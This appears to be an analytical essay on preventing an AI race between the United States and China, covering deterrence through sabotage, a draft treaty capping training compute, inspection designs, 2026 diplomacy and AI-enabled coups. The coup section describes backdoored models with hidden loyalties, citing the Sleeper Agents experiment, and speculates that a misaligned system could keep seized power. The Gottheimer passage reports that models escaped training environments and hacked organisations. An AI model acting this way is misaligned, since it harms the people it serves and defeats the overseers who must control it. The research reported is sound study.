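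Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. But far fewer strikes might be enough as long as the largest training runs depend on a handful of sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer this objection directly. They come closest when they advise leaving AI projects vulnerable and treating a rival as hostile if it protects its own projects and refuses to talk. But from abroad, ordinary security against criminals would look much like preparation for a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence. They think a race without it could also end in nuclear war, and they can't say whether deterrence or such a race is more likely to lead to one.

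Mazarr takes the opposite view of vulnerability and, like Frelinger and Mueller, wants the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Under his plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also invest enough to avoid falling far behind, watch Chinese progress closely, and disperse and protect its data centres so that an attack would gain China little.

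The plan depends on superintelligence arriving slowly. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, much sooner in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its military use. In that case, there would be no single moment when one side faced defeat. If he is wrong and a lead can grow very large within months, war would be the only way to stop a rival whose data centres were well protected.

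### Why a declining state might attack now

The speed of the change matters because of what James Fearon, in 1995, and Robert Powell, in later work, called a commitment problem. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. But when power is shifting, the rising state can't bind itself not to use its future strength. The declining state knows this, so rational governments might fight anyway.

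Suppose two states have 100 to divide in each of ten periods, or 1,000 in all, and the winner of a war takes everything that remains. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance after the first period. War reduces each side's payoff by 15.

1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of 1,000, minus 15, which is 485.
2. If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is 100.
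3. After that, 900 remains. Fighting would then bring it 10% of 900, minus 15, or 75, so its rival has no reason to offer it more than 75.
4. Peace is therefore worth at most 175, and the declining state attacks.

Both sides would do better to share everything equally, since each would get 500. The rising state could promise to do this, but after the first period it would get 450 by keeping its promise and 795 by fighting (90% of 900, minus 15). The declining state can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust the promise.

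If war instead costs each side 450, fighting immediately is worth only 50 to the declining state. Peace is worth at least 100 to that state if its rival gives it all of the first period's 100, even if it gets nothing afterwards. With these odds, peace becomes possible once war costs each side about 400, or 40% of everything at stake.

A slower decline also makes peace possible. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by five percentage points each period, it would still reach 10% after eight periods. But waiting through the first period would now be worth up to 490 (the 100, plus 45% of 900, minus 15), compared with 485 for fighting immediately. The same is true in every later period, so there is always a bargain that both sides prefer to war, even though war costs only 15. This supports Mazarr's confidence in a gradual transition and explains why Hendrycks and Khoja worry so much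 about automated research.

For nuclear-armed rivals, the high-cost version is more realistic. It also makes promises easier to keep, because when war costs 450, the rising state gets 450 by continuing to share after the first period and only 360 by fighting. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a declining state from being cheated later, unless superintelligence could disarm it. Even then, on these numbers, the declining state would get 100 by waiting and 50 by fighting at once, but a government might well regard subjugation as much worse than getting nothing.

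Sabotage is more tempting than war because its expected losses look small. Suppose a secret attack on an AI project were as likely to succeed as the war in the example, and had a one in ten chance of starting a war that would bring a loss of 450. The expected loss would be 45, and the attack would be worth a net 455. Nuclear weapons may therefore prevent an open attack on a rival's data centres but leave states willing to risk a secret one.

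The example leaves out a good deal, including the possibility that a dominant state might not use its power. Delaney suggests that the United States might leave China alone even after gaining a decisive advantage, because a confrontation would divert resources from its own rapid growth, but China could hardly rely on that.

### How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine the factors that push states towards preventive war and apply them to three AGI scenarios. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

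The finding about monopolies makes sense as a commitment problem, although discussions of MAIM usually assume that a country that has fallen behind will attack the leader. A state that alone has AGI is at the height of its relative power, which will decline as soon as a rival catches up. It may also be able to use its AI to attack more effectively. If America had AGI and saw that China was a few months from matching it, America might be more dangerous than China.

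The answer depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after an AGI suddenly appeared. Those who thought that whoever had AGI first would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

The RAND research leads Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, to ask in *Import AI 430* (2025) whether it is better to tell policymakers how much powerful AI could change the world or mostly to avoid the subject. Informing them might make an attack more likely, because a government that believes advanced AI is dangerous or decisive might strike first. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence works only if leaders already hold this belief, so keeping quiet would undermine MAIM.

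For now, neither American nor Chinese leaders seem to expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr reports that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there, while most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This outlook probably does more to keep the peace than any threat of sabotage.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

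No state is known to have attacked a rival to stop it from building superintelligence. The closest precedents are attempts to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons:

| Target | Action | What happened to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack but did not carry one out | Not delayed; China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Lost its reactor, then grew in secret |
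| Iran, about 2009–10 | Stuxnet damaged centrifuges | Delayed, then expanded |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Delayed; inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium |
| Iran, 2026 | The United States and Israel went to war with Iran | Too early to tell |

**China.** President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb so much that in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the following spring argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that bombing would at best delay the programme by a few years. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation.

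American intelligence errors support Arnold's objection. In late August 1964, analysts judged that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year, but China tested one seven weeks later. They had also expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium. The case is evidence against the idea that states will always attack rather than accept a dangerous rival. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because Johnson's advisers did not expect a few Chinese bombs to let China dominate the United States.

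Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, before it started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, so the attack ended one possible route to a plutonium bomb. But Saddam Hussein then put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Historians disagree about how close Iraq would have come to a bomb without the raid, but the raid clearly made the programme harder to detect.

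A similar attack on Syria had a better result for Israel. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building, and Syria does not appear to have tried again. Syria had fewer scientists than Iraq and had relied on North Korean help. A programme that depends on one building and foreign expertise is evidently easier to end than one with a broad base at home, and the American and Chinese AI industries both have a very broad base.

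**Stuxnet** is the case most like the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. The worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. It is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 of them. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years. Iran replaced the machines and was soon enriching more uranium than before. The attack did not start a war, which supports Hendrycks's preference for hacking over missiles, but it did not persuade Iran to stop.

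On 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists. The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards, Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and inspectors could no longer confirm where that uranium was.

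On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger war. This second attack, within nine months of the first, suggests that the first strikes had not settled the matter. It is too soon to say whether the second campaign ended the nuclear programme or drove it further into hiding; after the strike on Osirak, outsiders took ten years to find out what Iraq had done next.

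Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison of MAIM with the American effort against Iran is partly reasonable, because repeated sabotage and bombing did slow Iran down and MAIM only has to cause delay. But none of these targets had nuclear weapons when its enemies attacked or considered attacking. The United States and China both have them, so either would run a much greater risk by bombing the other's data centres than Israel ran by bombing Osirak.

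The Iranian case also shows how attacks can destroy a government's ability to see what its rival is doing, which deterrence depends on. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and let inspectors monitor the rest. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying, and Iran later resumed the enrichment it had given up. Any government considering limits on its AI in return for an American promise will know this history.

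## What have states proposed and agreed?

A government that doesn't want to rely on sabotage can try to negotiate. No treaty limits frontier AI, but four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a complete one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. Governments have proposed and agreed to much less. Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI and to set up an emergency line, and Britain has proposed international principles.

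### Limits on training and chips

The draft treaty sorts training runs by the compute they use:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no need to report it |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, unless the coalition makes an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

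The exceptions would cover uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The limits for general-purpose models are very low. Grok 4 used 500 times the compute the draft would allow, and even DeepSeek-V3, a fairly economical Chinese model from 2024, used three times the limit. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that were already over the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using them, partly because many have public weights that nobody could recall.

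Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because algorithms keep improving. If algorithms have improved tenfold since they wrote the draft, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, a model trained at the limit today would be about as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP then. Governments that adopted the draft now might have to start with a lower limit.

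To enforce these limits, each country would move its AI chips into sites that foreign inspectors could visit. The rule would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register every chip in them. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but they would need permission to move them. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

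Under Scher and colleagues' fairly optimistic assumptions about speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A forbidden training run on a cluster just under the size limit would therefore be very slow.

Finding all these clusters would be difficult. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be hard to find. Sixteen H100s draw only about 22 kW, too little to stand out among the world's many thousands of small data centres. To find the small clusters, a foreign government would depend mostly on the host country's police and sales records, the sources it has least reason to trust.

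The draft also requires chips to be switched off if inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing. Because verification tools are still unfinished, this rule could close many data centres or require inspectors to be on site all the time.

### Limits on research

Better algorithms would soon make a limit on compute alone ineffective. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would fall below the reporting limit in a little over four years. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would take two years.

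The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training across distant sites, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A new international body would ban some of this research and allow the rest under supervision. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease or designing materials, could continue.

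Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Inspectors could manage to watch that many people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI without attracting attention.

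One precedent for secret science is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech. An American law against publishing AI research would face the same question.

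The provision that lets people keep running existing models has become outdated fastest. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. They also wrote that once a model could largely automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. A year later, Claude was writing almost all of the code for Anthropic's safety research. The research ban would still forbid using such a model to invent better training methods, but inspectors would have to check what the model was doing as well as which model it was.

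### Enforcement and a gradual start

A member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, it could hack the project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to explain its reasons in public, limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the danger had passed. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

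This puts the threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) into a treaty. The red line is much clearer, because an undeclared building with 10,000 AI chips is plainly a violation, whereas two governments can disagree for months about whether a laboratory has fully automated its research. But the promise not to retaliate would bind only members. If Russia stayed outside the coalition, attacking a Russian data centre would be as dangerous as it is now.

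A member could attack without permission. A council, made up at first of the United States and China, would review the attack afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, either country could block a finding against itself. A member could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but would first have to disable its AI chips or hand them over. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement would be difficult to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

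They do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They describe one possible path:

1. The American and Chinese leaders jointly promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries begin to track chips and do research on verification.
2. Senior officials get secure channels. Each country gives the other a confidential yearly account of its most important AI systems and data centres, and notice of large training runs.
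3. The two countries negotiate limits and test inspections.
4. They put the full treaty into force with other countries.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment and other problems.
6. The world builds superintelligence once those problems are solved.

### What would the treaty cost?

Scher and colleagues admit that the world would lose useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. The lost benefits are the hardest of these to dismiss. The draft permits narrow medical AI, but a better general-purpose model might also speed up medical research, and many of the patients it could have helped would die during a halt of several decades.

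Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. In the 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks, and the rest put it lower. Someone who puts it at 0.1%, or who thinks five years would be enough to solve alignment, could reasonably reject a halt of this length. Scher and colleagues grant that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want governments to count on it.

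The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would also have their own reasons to refuse. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and would lose the most from a halt. China would have to stop developing better AI chips while it is trying to end its dependence on foreign ones, and it would need American consent to buy foreign chipmaking equipment. Each country would also have to let the other's inspectors veto medium-sized training runs on its territory.

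Critics also worry that the treaty would help authoritarian governments by giving them a register of AI chips, a list of researchers to watch and a legal reason to punish those researchers. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. This comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and its owners can control it, but the new surveillance powers would exist from the first day. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting and international control over how governments use those powers.

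The most immediate problem is that hardly any government wants such a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeat in the conference version of their paper that the political will does not exist, and that progress in AI could make the plan less effective. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that the same is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that an alarming accident or a surge of public support could change that. Most nuclear rules came after crises. But a crisis might equally lead governments to race harder, especially if they blamed one another for it.

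### Who could demand an inspection?

A treaty needs someone to investigate suspicions. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses and looked for an equivalent of each in AI. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal from Uppsala University, want a new organisation with a worldwide monitoring network. Several sovereign states could also do without a central body and share the work of deterrence, each watching with its own spies and threatening sabotage. These designs give the power to start an inspection to different people:

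| Design | Who may demand an inspection | What follows a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Any member may ask, but the United States and China must both agree | Sanctions or loss of chips, then sabotage or attack |
| The IAEA's nuclear rules, applied to AI | The agency | Its board reports the state to the UN Security Council |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues' network | Any member, or an automatic trigger | Not specified |
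| Deterrence shared among several states | Any state that can back its demand with a threat | Sabotage by one or more of them |

The first design has a serious flaw because China and the United States could each veto inspections of suspected sites of their own. Scher and colleagues took the idea of short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates for the veto with permanent monitoring of declared sites and with national spying, and using the veto would look like an admission of guilt. The draft would still work better if neither country could block inspections of its own sites.

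Under the nuclear rules, the International Atomic Energy Agency can demand access to sites on its own authority. In 1993 it asked to inspect two sites in North Korea, partly because of American satellite pictures. North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. This procedure would be even weaker for AI, because the United States and China are the most likely violators of an AI treaty and each has a veto in the Security Council.

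The tools that Krawec rates as easiest require little from anyone. The highest rating goes to a database of public information. The IAEA has one that collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check each entry. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without asking any government or company. Voluntary reports by AI companies get a medium rating, since companies already publish some information about the risks of their models. A compulsory list of all the hardware in a data centre, which is the closest of the three to what a treaty would need, gets a low rating because nobody has the authority to demand it.

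Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties. They found that two-party treaties nearly always rely on the parties to inspect each other, while treaties with many members use an international inspectorate about half the time. For AI, they propose continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, with visits when something looks wrong. They want unusual patterns of compute to trigger inspections automatically because states have been unwilling to accuse a country that has a great power as its patron. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, have never used their right to demand a short-notice inspection.

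Automatic triggers would remove this political obstacle but might cause too many inspections. If the network watched 1,000 sites and each set off a false alarm once every three years, there would be more than 330 unnecessary inspections a year. Scher and colleagues' draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country. Skilled inspectors would also be hard to recruit, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open what should happen to a state that the inspectors catch, and automatic triggers would be of limited use if any great power could ignore the result.

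Shared deterrence avoids the veto, since any capable state can act alone. But the risk of a mistake rises with the number of states. If five states each had an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly deciding that a project was dangerous, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 23%. States could reduce this risk by agreeing to pool their evidence before any of them acted, though they would then need some of the arrangements that a treaty requires. Each state might also leave the dangerous work of deterrence to the others.

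### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 a group of employees at AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking for some of the preparatory work. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories that day from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Of these, 267, almost a quarter, signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By 4 August there were more than 1,300 signatories.

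A statement, most of which appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that automated AI research may advance faster than people can understand or control the results. It says that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support work with other countries on technical methods and rules that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

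The statement asks for the means to slow down and leaves the decision to use them for later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it does not call for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise describes the aim as being able to slow down if necessary. Someone who expects that a slowdown will never be needed could sign the statement, which helps to explain the number of signatures. In Scher and colleagues' sequence, the request belongs mostly to the first stage.

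The signatories know the technology better than almost anyone, but their companies also profit from it. A tool that slowed all frontier AI development would restrain their own employers too, so there is less reason to suspect self-interest than if they had said only that rivals should slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also discussed the "need" for a slowdown. Axios describes a consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can risk starting one alone.

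Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed the statement after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He wants mandatory rules, which is more than the statement asks for.

### The American and Chinese texts

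The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. Later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. China's foreign ministry said the "two leading AI powers" should promote the technology and improve its governance for the good of the world, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

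Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was to lead the American side in AI talks with China, reportedly set for September. Expectations were modest. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, who thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model.

Xi visited Washington in September. The summit seemed to have ended without a formal agreement on AI, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, described it that way on 25 September. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, and China's State Council published its own account the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the wording of both:

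| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency line | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
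| Limits on AI | None | None |
| Inspections | None | None |

The US and Chinese texts are almost the same in substance, but they use different names for the subject. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference is probably harmless as long as everyone knows that the two terms mean the same thing. It could matter in a dispute, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident might argue that the model involved was not a superintelligence.

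Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The AI channel lets each government warn the other, but no published commitment requires either to do so. Older agreements were more specific. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and in 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.

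A hotline is also useful only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and colleagues therefore want the two governments to talk regularly before a crisis. These talks might help even if they produced no agreement, because officials who know each other are more likely to believe a warning that an attack came from an escaped AI system and that nobody ordered it.

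### What happened in November

On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the two governments were still developing the channel. They also planned to share their methods for testing advanced models. This would be useful because two countries that test models in the same way can more easily agree on which ones are dangerous.

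Trump and Xi discussed AI again that month in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, said AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

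If Bessent's description is accurate, the promise would extend the one about nuclear weapons to all military uses. It would also be almost impossible to check, because an officer who approves a list of targets in two seconds has still taken part in the decision, and an outsider could not distinguish that approval from a careful review.

By early December, the two countries had a dialogue, a plan for an emergency channel and some shared language about human control. No published commitment between them limits the size of training runs, requires notice of them, or allows inspectors into data centres. The first of Scher and colleagues' stages calls for a joint promise about cyberattacks and for both countries to track their chips. The two countries have not finished that stage, but they have started on the channels in the second.

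### What the two governments want

The Trump administration's main aim is to stay ahead of China. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). American officials have a reason to talk even if they share Trump's view. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials say that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China can learn the same things about the United States from such talks.

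The administration is also willing to restrict American AI when it sees a threat to security. The Washington Examiner reports that in June the administration pressed Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. So the United States can take a frontier model out of use at short notice, but it has not offered to let another country decide when to do so.

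China presents itself as the more cautious power, but it also wants better access to technology. Fudan University noted before the talks that trade negotiators on both sides were now mainly in charge of AI, and expected the discussions to lean towards export controls and the governance of models. That agenda has an advantage for China, which could ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety. The United States would then have to decide whether an agreement was worth giving up some of its lead.

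Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. They expected the United States to tighten its controls whatever happened, and thought this would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. If Chinese officials share this view, they have little reason to accept limits that would preserve the American lead.

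### Britain and the other middle powers

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement that would include many more countries. In his speech *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, and it wants to use the year to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

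The proposal goes further than the American and Chinese texts by mentioning disclosure and independent checks. But "independent checks" could mean anything from a company hiring its own auditor to foreign inspectors entering a data centre. The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could remove whatever it disliked, and G20 declarations are not legally binding. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. However, a parliamentary committee had called for a law in September. Britain would have a stronger case abroad if it already required independent checks at home.

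At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South. Countries that can't build frontier models need someone to supply them, and they would suffer from an accident or a war over AI despite having had no say in the race. Middle powers therefore have a strong interest in common rules, but also a reason not to offend their supplier.

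Scher and colleagues' treaty would offer these countries security and supervised access to AI chips, and would deny the chips to those that stayed out. It would give them much less influence, because only the United States and China would have a vote at the start, though the council could admit more members. A British company that wanted to train a medium-sized model in Manchester would need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and the British government could not overrule either.

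## Who checks the governments and companies that hold the compute?

A balance of power between states limits what they can do to each other, but a government can still repress its own people. The Soviet Union had rough nuclear parity with the United States from about 1970, and its secret police kept jailing dissidents. Soviet military strength also discouraged other countries from intervening. When Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, the United States stayed out, largely because it feared a wider war.

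Advanced AI could make this worse. States that expect sabotage will keep their best AI projects secret and give few people access to them. The American and Chinese governments could then check each other while each became impossible to remove at home.

### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that AI could let a handful of people take over a country, even an established democracy. They mean AI that would be better than the top human experts at work such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

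The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policy, and any of these people may refuse. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to prevent Algerian independence. President de Gaulle appealed to the army by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days.

If AI did these jobs, fewer people could refuse. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, each of whom has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all 20 obey only 12% of the time. If AI replaces 15 of them, the plot needs only the other five to obey, and the chance of that is 59%. Real commanders watch each other, so one refusal may lead to many, but the plot could still fail in fewer ways if it needed fewer people.

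An AI workforce could be openly loyal to the head of an institution instead of to the law, or it could have a hidden loyalty. Someone at a developer might train a model to behave normally in tests but serve one person's interests, and the army and the ministries might then buy it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a crude version of this technique in *Sleeper Agents* by training a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden flaws when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

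A few people might also have AI that nobody else can use. If automated research put one project far ahead, its leaders could direct huge numbers of expert-level systems before the public knew such systems existed.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers.

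Using several suppliers looks like the most robust of these safeguards. If three companies' models each controlled a third of an army's drones, a hidden loyalty in one model would compromise only a third of them. Audits for hidden loyalties need better tools than researchers have, and sharing models more widely makes theft and misuse more likely. A government's principles for its own conduct are weakest against a leader who intends to break them, so some legislators want binding law. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin had introduced a bill to bar the Defense Department from using AI to spy on Americans or to launch nuclear weapons.

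There are reasons to doubt that such a coup is close. Armies still consist mostly of people, and a plotter's opponents would have AI too. Developers could also build models that refuse to help with a coup, which would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide, but whoever controls the training can remove that refusal. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that the plotter would also have to trust the AI to seize power and then hand it over. With few people left to check on it, a misaligned system could easily keep the power for itself. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but if one went ahead anyway, everyone else would be exposed to it too.

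### What state laws require of companies

Frontier developers in the United States already face some legal checks, mostly from the states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main requirements:

| Law | In force from | What large frontier developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
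| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's own account of the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California also requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This matters because a company can use a powerful model internally long before the public can buy it.

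The penalties are small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but its law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company could easily afford that to avoid embarrassing disclosures. The laws probably work mainly by getting companies to make public promises that journalists, investors and employees can compare with what the companies do.

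The Illinois audits go further because someone outside the company will check. But according to Transformer, the auditors will assess only whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. In June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal bill that would also have auditors judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' advice, although an aide to Trahan said the final bill would. In exchange, the bill would block state laws on developing AI models for three years. Transformer called it the best AI safety bill yet but expected it to fail.

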